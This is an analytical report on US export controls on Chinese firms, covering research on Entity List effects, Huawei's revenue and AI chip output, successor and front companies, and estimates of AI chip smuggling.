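In *Technological Decoupling* (2024), the World Bank researchers Cao, de Nicola and colleagues identified 182 listed Chinese firms in a worldwide patent database and compared those that BIS added between 2013 and 2019 with similar firms in the same sectors. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 percent. When they adjusted for patent quality, measured by how many later patents cited each one within three years, the fall was 14 percent.

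The entire decline came from firms that had previously invented with people in the United States. After listing, they worked with fewer American inventors and filed fewer patents. Listed firms with no such history did not file fewer, and if anything filed patents in more years than before. So a listing seems to reduce research mainly by cutting off collaborators. Cao and colleagues also found that the most innovative firms, those in the top tenth of their industry by past patents, lost less.

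This is somewhat surprising, because the law still allows Americans to do fundamental research with a listed party if the work stays publishable. The fall may reflect caution on the American side, or work that was never meant for publication.

These studies disagree partly because they cover different firms. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a research poster from Peking University's Guanghua School of Management, counts 670 Chinese entities on the Entity List, of which only 46 trade on the mainland stock market. A study of publicly traded companies therefore covers a small minority of the list, and these companies are likely to be larger and better connected than the rest. Cao and colleagues needed only patent records, so they could include private firms.

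Studies could also easily reach different conclusions depending on whether they look at the first two years after listing or the fifth. Yu, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, studied Chinese companies from 2010 to 2017. They found that export controls hurt firms in the short run, as firms imported worse products, lost foreign business and had less to spend on research, but pushed them to innovate on their own in the longer run. Albertson and colleagues found a small recovery in intangible assets four and five years after listing, which they think may come from new patents.

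Even a real increase in research may not mean that a company can do more. For example, a firm might spend 100 million yuan a year on research before its listing, all on new products. If it then spends 130 million, but 50 million goes to replacing American design software that it used to license, its research budget has risen by 30 percent but its spending on new products has fallen by 20 percent. The firm may file many patents on the replacement software, which most of these studies would count as innovation, even though it has only replaced something it used to buy.

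The replacement may still be valuable in the long run. The firm can no longer lose that software to an American decision, and might be able to sell it to other Chinese companies. If this happened on a large scale, listings would constrain companies for a few years and then make the next round of controls less effective. The studies here do not show whether that has happened, because they measure spending and patents, not product quality.

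Patents can also understate a firm's research. Cao and colleagues point out that a listed firm may lose foreign customers and then have less reason to file patents abroad, even if it is inventing as much as before. Firms that worry about attracting attention may file less at home as well. AI developers are easier to assess than most of the companies in these studies, because many release models that anyone can test.

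### New suppliers for the listed firms, lost sales for American ones

Listing a company also affects its suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, uses a database of supplier-customer links to identify American companies that sold to Chinese firms on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or the Unverified List. It compares these suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

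The suppliers dropped the listed customers, as the law intended. They also ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often than the comparison firms did, and started 60 to 68 percent fewer relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared further listings, or that an unlisted buyer would pass the goods on to a listed one.

This caution makes life harder for front companies, since a nervous supplier is likely to turn away a small, unknown Chinese buyer. It may also have led Albertson and colleagues to underestimate the losses of listed firms, because the unlisted Chinese firms in their comparison group may have lost American suppliers too. Ahn, writing about Russia, raises a possible error in the opposite direction. When customers move their orders from a listed firm to an unlisted competitor, the competitor's gain makes the listed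 firm's loss look bigger than it was. Nobody has worked out which error is larger in the Chinese case.

In the three years after a listing, the American suppliers gained no extra customers at home or in allied countries to replace the lost business. Their revenue was 8.6 percent lower and their employment 6.6 percent lower than those of the comparison firms. Banks lent them less and charged them more. Their investment in plant and equipment did not change significantly.

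Investors reacted within days. The share prices of affected suppliers fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what the market would have predicted, an average loss of $857 million per company and about $130 billion across all 156. These losses in market value reflect what investors expected the listings to cost over many years, rather than lost sales. The estimates for revenue and jobs may also be a little high, because Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 suppliers whose share prices had reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first. They say that including these suppliers gives similar but noisier results.

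The listed Chinese firms lost American suppliers and added Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Foreign companies that already sold to them, and that Crosignani and colleagues treated as exempt from the US controls, saw their revenue rise after the listings, especially if they were based in countries allied with the United States. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits onto chips, which kept selling to Chinese firms for several years until the Dutch government restricted its exports. Investors seem to have expected this kind of switch. According to the Peking University poster, shares in the listed firms' Chinese suppliers gained 3.48 percent in the roughly three weeks around a listing, while shares in their American suppliers lost 2.93 percent.

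A count of suppliers doesn't show whether the new ones were as good as the old. A company that replaces an American chip supplier with a Chinese one has the same number of suppliers, even if the new chips are slower. That may be how listed firms could fill the gaps in their supply chains and still lose so much revenue. Crosignani and colleagues also relied on filings, news reports and similar sources, which would not show smuggled goods, and they found supplier data for only 92 of the 732 Chinese entities on the three lists.

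The losses to American suppliers matter to the policy because they are often the companies whose lead the controls are meant to protect. The losses may also grow as the controls spread. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*, a published debate with Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, includes the reply that lost sales are the wrong measure. On this view, the policy should be judged by how American companies stand against their competitors, and the real danger is that foreign suppliers help China reach the frontier anyway. This is a fair objection to judging the policy by the $130 billion, but Crosignani and colleagues also found that foreign suppliers did step in and sell more to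 the listed firms. A listing that only American suppliers obey costs those suppliers money and leaves the target with other places to buy. How much it constrains the target then depends on how much worse the other suppliers are, which varies a great deal by product.

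## What the listing of Huawei cut off, and when

Huawei makes telecoms equipment, phones and the Ascend line of AI processors. It did far better in its first year on the Entity List than the smaller firms that Albertson and colleagues studied. Its revenue grew by 19 percent in 2019, the year BIS listed it, and fell only after BIS extended the controls in 2020 to chips made in foreign factories.

### The 2019 listing left the chip factories alone

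BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on 16 May 2019. Its notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), cites an indictment accusing Huawei of supplying Iran with American goods and banking services without a licence. Suppliers now needed a licence to send the listed companies any item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. BIS included the affiliates because it expected Huawei to use them to get around the restrictions. Two later rounds brought the total to 153 companies.

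Days after the listing, BIS issued a temporary general licence that let suppliers keep existing Huawei networks and phones running. The licence was meant to give Huawei's customers time to find other suppliers, according to BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). One trade group told BIS that as many as a quarter of rural US carriers used Huawei equipment. BIS kept extending the licence until August 2020, when it let everything lapse except permission to work with Huawei on security flaws.

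The bigger gap concerned chips. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed processors, and Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactured them. Foreign-made goods with a small enough share of US content fall outside the EAR. TSMC used American machines, but these didn't count towards that share because they don't become part of the chip. Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2020), a US law firm, described the 2020 rule as largely a response to Huawei's use of this exception.

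Huawei shipped 240 million smartphones in 2019, 17 percent more than in 2018, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei's Revenue Hits Record $122 Billion in 2019 Despite U.S. Ban*. Huawei reported that revenue from its consumer business, which includes phones, rose 34 percent to 467.3 billion yuan. The listing may still have reduced its revenue, because the total for the year was below the company's own projection.

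### How the foreign direct product rule reached them

In May 2020 BIS rewrote its foreign direct product rule for Huawei and its listed affiliates. In its final form, a factory outside the United States needs a US licence for a chip if two conditions hold:

1. The chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is.
2. The factory knows that the chip will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders, or that Huawei is a party to the sale, for example as purchaser or end user.

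The rule no longer depended on the share of US content. Practically every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule reached almost all of Huawei's possible manufacturers.

The May version applied only to chips that used Huawei's own designs or technology. Huawei could still have bought a phone processor that another company had designed for general sale, even one made on the same production line at TSMC. In August BIS closed this gap by extending the rule to chips from the relevant plants "no matter from whose design". *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, emphasises that the change captured a wide range of off-the-shelf products. Officials would still consider licences case by case for chips that supported only 4G or older networks.

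BIS also gave factories time to deliver chips already in production. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, explained that factories had until 14 September to deliver items they had started making before 15 May 2020. Huawei therefore had four months to take delivery, which is probably one reason its revenue held up that year.

The figures up to 2021 come from Huawei's *Annual Report 2021*, and the later ones from press reports of its results:

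| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change | What the United States had cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | +19.5% | Nothing through the Entity List |
| 2019 | 858.8 | +19.1% | Items subject to the EAR, from May |
| 2020 | 891.4 | +3.8% | Most foreign-made chips too, from September |
| 2021 | 636.8 | −28.6% | The same, for the whole year |
| 2024 | 862 | +22.4% | The same, plus advanced memory from December |
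| 2025 | 880.9 | +2.2% | The same |

The timing points strongly to the chip rule, but the rule can't explain all of the fall in 2021. According to Chinascope's *ESMC*, consumer revenue dropped by 49.6 percent that year, and Huawei attributed the drop to US sanctions, Covid and weaker demand. Huawei had also sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020. Honor was not on the Entity List, so it could keep buying chips and selling phones under its new owners. Huawei lost Honor's sales, but some of them stayed in China's phone industry.

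Profit would have been a misleading measure of the listing's effect. Li (2022) reported in *Huawei Logs First Annual Revenue Drop* that net profit rose 76 percent in 2021 because Huawei had sold assets and become more efficient.

### The recovery

In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor was made in China by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's leading contract chipmaker. The processor was of the 7-nanometre class, though US controls were supposed to keep Chinese factories from going beyond 14 or 16 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC used older machines and split each pattern into several exposures. This method is slow and wastes more chips. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a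 finished Ascend processor, while TSMC takes about three months for similar technology.

By early 2025, Fortune (2025) was describing Huawei as thriving, and the company was again China's top smartphone seller that year, according to eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025* (2026). But Reuters' *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Barely a Tenth of 2024* (2026) reported that Huawei still suffered from losing access to advanced chips and Google's Android system.

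Both descriptions are fair. Huawei's revenue has nearly returned to its 2020 peak, but the company had been growing by 19 percent a year and has had no net growth in the five years since. If revenue had grown by 5 percent a year after 2020, it would have reached about 1,140 billion yuan in 2025. Actual revenue was 23 percent lower. The 5 percent rate is only an illustration, since nobody knows how fast Huawei would have grown in a shrinking Chinese phone market.

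Huawei's research spending rose despite the fall in its revenue, both in yuan and as a share of revenue. It spent 142.7 billion yuan in 2021, its highest in ten years, and 192.3 billion in 2025, according to Huawei (2026).

### TSMC dies ordered by another company

TSMC made the original Ascend 910, an AI processor, before the 2020 rule stopped it from supplying Huawei. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a newer model, the Ascend 910B, and found that it contained a die made by TSMC. A die is a single piece of silicon, and this one does the computing. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, the die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer.

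Clarke noted in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that Sophgo was not on a US list at the time. The foreign direct product rule applies only if the factory knows that the chip is for Huawei. TSMC therefore had no reason under the rule to refuse Sophgo's order unless TSMC's own checks connected the two companies. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

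TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, began an internal investigation and informed the US and Taiwanese governments. Huawei already had the dies by the time BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. US officials told CSIS that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number at more than 2.9 million.

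Either number is large compared with Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues estimated that it shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly the 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the newer 910C. A 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C contains two, so two years of shipments needed about 2 million dies. Even on the lower estimate, the TSMC dies could have supplied nearly all of them, although Huawei also used some from SMIC. Patel and colleagues concluded that output would have been much lower without the TSMC stock.

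They also believed, as of September 2025, that Huawei was still using shell companies to obtain network switches and a data-centre processor from TSMC. They thought the customer checks introduced since the Sophgo affair were insufficient.

### Ascend output and quality in late 2026

Memory is now the main limit on production. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the computing dies. The United States announced controls on sales of advanced HBM to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. The month's notice let Chinese buyers stock up on a large scale. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time, enough for roughly 860,000 Ascend 910Cs.

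Patel and colleagues expected these stocks to run out and predicted that Huawei would be unable to make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign memory. The research institute Epoch AI now estimates that it will make 1.5 million this year, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei itself expects the same number. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests why the earlier forecast was too low:

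| Processor | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the units use memory that Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for the leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage when a model reads the user's prompt, which depends less on fast memory than writing the answer does. The 910Cs and the last group in the table, together another third of the units, still rely on foreign HBM.

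The processors are also slower than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, though its memory is about as fast. On the low-precision arithmetic often used to run models, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950, or about 3.4 times as fast per dollar if the Ascend costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes. Huawei partly compensates by linking 384 processors into one system, while Nvidia's equivalent links 72.

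Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026, and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would be under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of the estimate's range. These figures are based on the chips' rated speeds and probably overstate Huawei's relative output, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's.

In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next processor, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

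### Did the controls cost Huawei years or build a rival?

Patel and colleagues argue that the controls have greatly hurt Huawei, and calculate that it could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if memory had not been scarce. The effect of the listing itself is easier to see in phones, because TSMC still makes processors for Oppo and Xiaomi, Chinese competitors that are not listed, while Huawei depends on SMIC.

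This view doesn't easily explain the Mate 60 Pro, the recovery of Huawei's revenue or the 1.5 million Ascends, which show Huawei adapting faster than many expected. People who hold it also tend to treat the gap between Huawei and Nvidia as damage done by the controls. Nvidia would almost certainly have been ahead anyway, so a gap of three to four years doesn't mean the controls set Huawei back by that long. And much of today's shortage comes from the country-wide controls on memory and chipmaking machines, which would hold back an unlisted Chinese chip designer as well.

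Others think the controls created a domestic competitor. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei executive Eric Xu says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, roughly a tenth of its total 2025 revenue. The company is also exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

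Huawei was designing its own processors before BIS listed it, and its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon, was among the first affiliates listed. The controls gave Huawei a reason to build factories and left it a home market with little competition from Nvidia. Much of that market opened up because of the country-wide controls on Nvidia's chips, so the Entity List entry was only partly responsible. Patel and colleagues also think that Beijing wanted its own supply of AI hardware regardless of the controls. The controls don't seem to have made Huawei a self-sufficient rival by 2025, since so much of its output in 2024 and 2025 depended on TSMC dies and Korean memory.

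The next two years should help settle whether the controls built a rival, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign components in 2026. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, its computing output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China produces for it in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent. If Huawei does much better than that without foreign parts, the argument that the controls built a rival will look much stronger.

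## Finding the replacement companies and brokers

Huawei obtained its TSMC dies because Sophgo, which ordered them, was not on a US list. A listed company can keep getting supplies in four other main ways. It can change its name, its former staff can start another company, an unlisted subsidiary can buy the goods, or a trading company in a third country can resell them.

### Taking a new name

Tenco Technology Company has distributed electronic components from Shenzhen since 1996. BIS listed it in May 2019 for trying to buy US goods for Iran's weapons programmes, according to Iran Watch's *Tenco Technology Company Ltd* (2019). The profile lists two other names for the company, both containing "Tenco".

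BIS has since amended the entry three times. In December 2022 it added an alias and an address (Federal Register, 2022). The latest amendment, *Addition of Entities and Revision of Entries on the Entity List* (Federal Register, 2024), added three more aliases in July 2024, bringing the total to seven. They include Redd Forest Technology and Shenzhen Shengfaweiye Electronic, which an exporter could not connect with Tenco from the names alone. Three of the seven are versions of one name, Yikeshu, so Tenco had fewer than seven new identities.

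An exporter that checked only names could have supplied Tenco under a new name until BIS published that name. BIS gave no dates for the name changes, so nobody outside the government can tell how long each new name went unlisted. BIS's amendments to Tenco's entry came 19 to 24 months apart. BIS was quicker with HSJ Electronics, another Chinese company, adding one alias and four addresses a year after listing it.

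### Starting a successor company

BIS listed Sugon, the Chinese maker of servers and supercomputers, in June 2019. That December, Sugon vice-president Qin Xiaoning led about 200 former Sugon employees in founding the server maker Nettrix, according to public records that Asia Times collected. Tom's Hardware reported that Nettrix became one of China's largest makers of AI servers within six months. By the end of 2022 it had more than a hundred partners, including Intel and Nvidia, and in 2023 it was the country's third-largest supplier of servers with graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI.

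The New York Times drew attention to the connection in August 2024. Its reporters used procurement documents to show that Nettrix had sold servers to several of Sugon's customers, and found that executives of the two companies still shared an office complex. Some of the evidence had been public for years. A 2021 marketing brochure for a Sugon server mentioned Nettrix, and a 2022 share prospectus named Qin as a partner in an investment fund with two people who had led Sugon.

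Nettrix says it didn't help Sugon get around the sanctions. Sugon says it owns no shares in Nettrix and only does business with it, and that it laid off hundreds of people after the listing. BIS listed Nettrix in 2025 for developing supercomputers and giving Sugon "significant manufacturing capabilities", according to The Wire China. By then Nettrix had been in business for more than five years.

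Any sales that moved from Sugon to Nettrix would look like losses in Sugon's accounts, and Albertson and colleagues could not rule out this problem in their sample.

The Wire China found signs of another successor. Changkuai Computing says it was founded in 2023, but its website registration number belongs to Hygon, a listed chip company whose top shareholder is Sugon. The same three inventors' names appear on patents filed by Changkuai, Sugon and Nettrix, which is hard to explain as a coincidence. None of the companies answered the reporters' questions.

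A replacement company inside China was more useful in 2020, before the country-wide chip controls, than it is now. Being unlisted has regained some value since BIS began reviewing H200 licences case by case. The Wire China cites a Reuters report that Maginfra, a company registered in February 2025, won one of these licences. Maginfra's address is in the same office complex as one used by a subsidiary of Inspur, a blacklisted server maker. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, from November 2026, describes licensed buyers with empty offices and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. The licences have mattered little so far because Beijing has blocked most H200 imports.

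### Buying through an unlisted subsidiary

When BIS listed Inspur in March 2023, the company already had subsidiaries that BIS had not listed, so it didn't need to create a replacement. One of them, Haucore, was still receiving Western chipmaking equipment in the summer of 2024, including a deposition machine from California and a lithography machine from Germany. The sanctions research firm Kharon found the purchases in tender documents. The sales may well have been legal if Haucore wasn't buying for its parent.

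Inspur's American business is a larger case. Within five months of the listing, Inspur was calling its California unit Aivres Systems instead of Inspur Systems in its accounts. The unit kept the same offices and staff, according to a summary in Eastern Mirror of a 2026 New York Times investigation. BIS listed six more Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, but not Aivres.

Reporters reviewed thousands of shipping records, company documents and supply contracts. They found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to Asia Times. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Federal officials are looking into the business.

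It isn't clear how much of this equipment went to China. Eastern Mirror's summary says that the exports were diverted there from Southeast Asia. Asia Times says that the equipment served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, which could have rented it remotely. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that some Aivres servers had been moved to China, a transfer that would need a licence. The $5.6 billion therefore measures the business that continued after the listing, not the amount of smuggling.

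The Entity List is poorly suited to a case like this. It cannot include US persons, which probably rules out a California company, and Inspur's reported 33 percent stake in Aivres was below the Affiliates Rule's threshold. Aivres is not unique. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported in November 2026 that at least two of Nvidia's California customers had Chinese owners.

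### Reselling through a third country

Trading companies can supply a listed party without any corporate tie to it. In August 2024, BIS listed All Global Trading Elektronik under Turkey, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, citing its links to networks that sent US technology to Russia (Federal Register, 2024).

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit in Washington that investigates illicit networks, searched Southeast Asian trade data for AI chips. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips in the six months to January 2026. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the trade, and the court cases are far larger.

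The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others in March 2026. The indictment did not name the company. Prosecutors allege a conspiracy that began around October 2023 to divert about $2.5 billion of US AI technology to China. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that one defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

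An intermediary bought servers worth $2.5 billion. Prosecutors say most of the servers went on to China, but they specifically trace only $510 million worth there, in April and May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). BIS had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment became public.

These are the largest US actions by value:

| US action | Announced | Value of goods | What officials allege or found |
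|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | March 2026 | About $2.5 billion | Servers sold to an intermediary, most then sent to China |
| Order for 750 servers | March 2026 | About $170 million | Three people falsely certified that the servers were not for China |
| Operation Gatekeeper | December 2025 | At least $160 million | Nvidia H100 and H200 chips smuggled to China |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | $126 million | Chipmaking equipment illegally shipped through a Korean subsidiary; $252 million civil penalty |

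BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a research institute's summary, is the source for the 750-server case. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), a law firm's note, is the source for Gatekeeper. The Gatekeeper scheme allegedly lasted eight months and exported directly from the United States, without a stop in Southeast Asia. The Applied Materials figures are from Fortune (2026).

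### How many AI chips smugglers have moved

Prosecutions cover only detected smuggling. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

The researchers modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server makers and send part of the stock on. The researchers based uncertain inputs, such as the number of fronts and the size of orders, on news reports, then ran the calculation many times with different random values to get a range of possible totals. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the computing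 capacity China acquired in 2024 for training models, but the range ran from 1 to 40 percent.

As a separate check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock totaled about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. The researchers call these data "patchy and likely unreliable", and one broker's stock could easily appear in several sellers' listings.

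In April 2026, Epoch AI published a median estimate that chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 H100s, about a third of all the computing power in China. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate is in H100-equivalents because one newer chip can match several older ones.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways and combined them:

1. It added up the chips in known cases of diversion, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had detected. Its median assumption is that investigators and journalists find a quarter of the trade.
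2. It multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

The first method depends most on the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The estimated total would be eight times higher at 10 percent than at 80 percent. Super Micro, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000, account for roughly 90 percent of the total from known cases. No court has ruled that Megaspeed diverted anything, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that it did not.

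Epoch AI also compares its figures with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Year covered | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.29 million |

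The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method from CNAS. All three rely on many of the same news reports. It is fairly safe to conclude that smuggling grew between 2024 and 2025, and that it amounts to hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. A more precise figure would need better evidence on how much smuggling goes undetected.

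The totals in these estimates are at most an upper limit on what companies on the Entity List have recovered through smuggling. Much of the smuggled supply probably goes to companies that BIS has never listed, since the country-wide controls cover them too.

### How long replacement takes and what it costs

In the documented cases, a replacement was ready within months and BIS took years to respond:

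| Listed party | Replacement | Time from listing to replacement | Time until BIS acted on the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenco | The same company under new names | Unknown | 19 to 24 months between amendments |
| Sugon | Nettrix | 6 months | More than 5 years |
| Inspur | Six subsidiaries | None | 24 months |
| Inspur | Aivres | None; new name within 5 months | Not listed as of September 2026 |

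These cases are not typical of all listings. Journalists investigate successful replacements, and a successor that failed after a year would attract no attention. But Nettrix and Aivres show how quickly a blacklisted server maker can be replaced when its staff and supplier relationships can move to another legal entity.

Brokers can be even faster for small orders. In 2024 a vendor in a Shenzhen electronics market offered to get restricted AI chips in two weeks, according to a New York Times report reprinted by The Japan Times (2024).

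Brokers add a markup, and Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one deal, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million. At the markups in these two deals, a buyer with a fixed budget would get 49 to 78 percent as many chips as at the original price, if officers seized none.

Some evidence suggests that AI chips were not severely scarce in China in 2024. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from that September that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Chinese data centres could hardly have charged less if they had all paid double for their chips and customers had been competing to rent them. Chips bought before the controls may explain part of the difference.

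Buyers of smuggled servers also cannot count on the manufacturer for repairs, because US law forbids anyone to service an item they know was exported illegally. A broken server may sit idle or need parts from another grey-market purchase. The resale price doesn't include this, so the true cost is higher by an unknown amount.

The penalties that smugglers face seem small next to the value of the trade. Fortune counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor smuggling to China in the year to May 2026. Excluding the $252 million Applied Materials penalty, which concerned chipmaking machines, leaves about $168 million. The chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2025 were worth roughly $8.5 billion, if they cost about as much per unit of computing power as the Super Micro servers. The remaining penalties come to about 2 percent of that, though this rough comparison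 leaves out prison sentences, which probably deter people more than fines do. CNAS calculated that smugglers' likely profits from three reported deals were more than double what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year.

### What trade data show about rerouting

Trade statistics can show whether goods take a new route after an export control, though smugglers rarely declare what they are carrying. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, uses monthly export data from 2017 to August 2024 for seven economies that make or trade chips. It compares products that the United States had restricted for all of China with products it had not.

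American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent, while American exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly. Equipment exports from the other six economies rose by 66 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year, with increases of 139 percent from the European Union and 65 percent from Japan. The overall rise took about eight months to appear and then lasted.

For chips, by contrast, the change in exports from the other economies was positive at first but turned negative after about eight months. Taiwan was the only one whose exports of both chips and equipment fell, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to its close ties with the American industry. The foreign direct product rule probably contributed too.

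Most of the extra equipment was European and Japanese firms' own machines, not rerouted American goods. These sales were usually legal, as ASML's were until the Dutch government intervened. Chinese factories may also have bought early because they expected more countries to impose controls. The 21 percent fall in chip exports probably understates the effect on advanced chips, because the trade categories also include ordinary chips that the controls don't cover.

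All these results concern country-wide controls. On the effect of listing a single company, Bonnet and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ando and others, which found that Japan's exports of high-end chips to China fell significantly after BIS listed Huawei. If Japanese suppliers had taken over American suppliers' business, those exports would have risen.

Russia offers a comparison, though the best measurements there cover all banned products rather than chips alone. Egorov and colleagues found that imports of these products fell 27 percent, so about three-quarters of the trade survived a ban by many governments at once. Fortune reports that everyday microcontrollers, the cheap chips that control machines, still reach Russia and turn up in its cruise missiles.

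AI servers should be harder to reroute than microcontrollers. Few companies make them, a single order can cost millions of dollars, and the machines need a data centre with a large power supply. A missile factory, by contrast, can get a handful of microcontrollers from any of thousands of distributors. But the price of an AI server also makes a broker's mark-up worth far more, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest this has been enough to attract large operations.

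### The claim that chip controls are futile

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, November 2024) argued that controls on AI hardware had become futile because Chinese companies were still getting restricted chips by stockpiling, smuggling and renting, and because better software was letting them train strong models on the weaker chips they could buy legally.

Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese technology company Tencent released that month. Tencent had trained it on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the US rules. Gupta and colleagues studied the published training code and described how Tencent made up for the slower hardware. The company split the model into specialised parts so that each calculation used only some of them, did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, and spread the model over many processors. They reported that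 Hunyuan-Large matched the best open models of the time on several tests.

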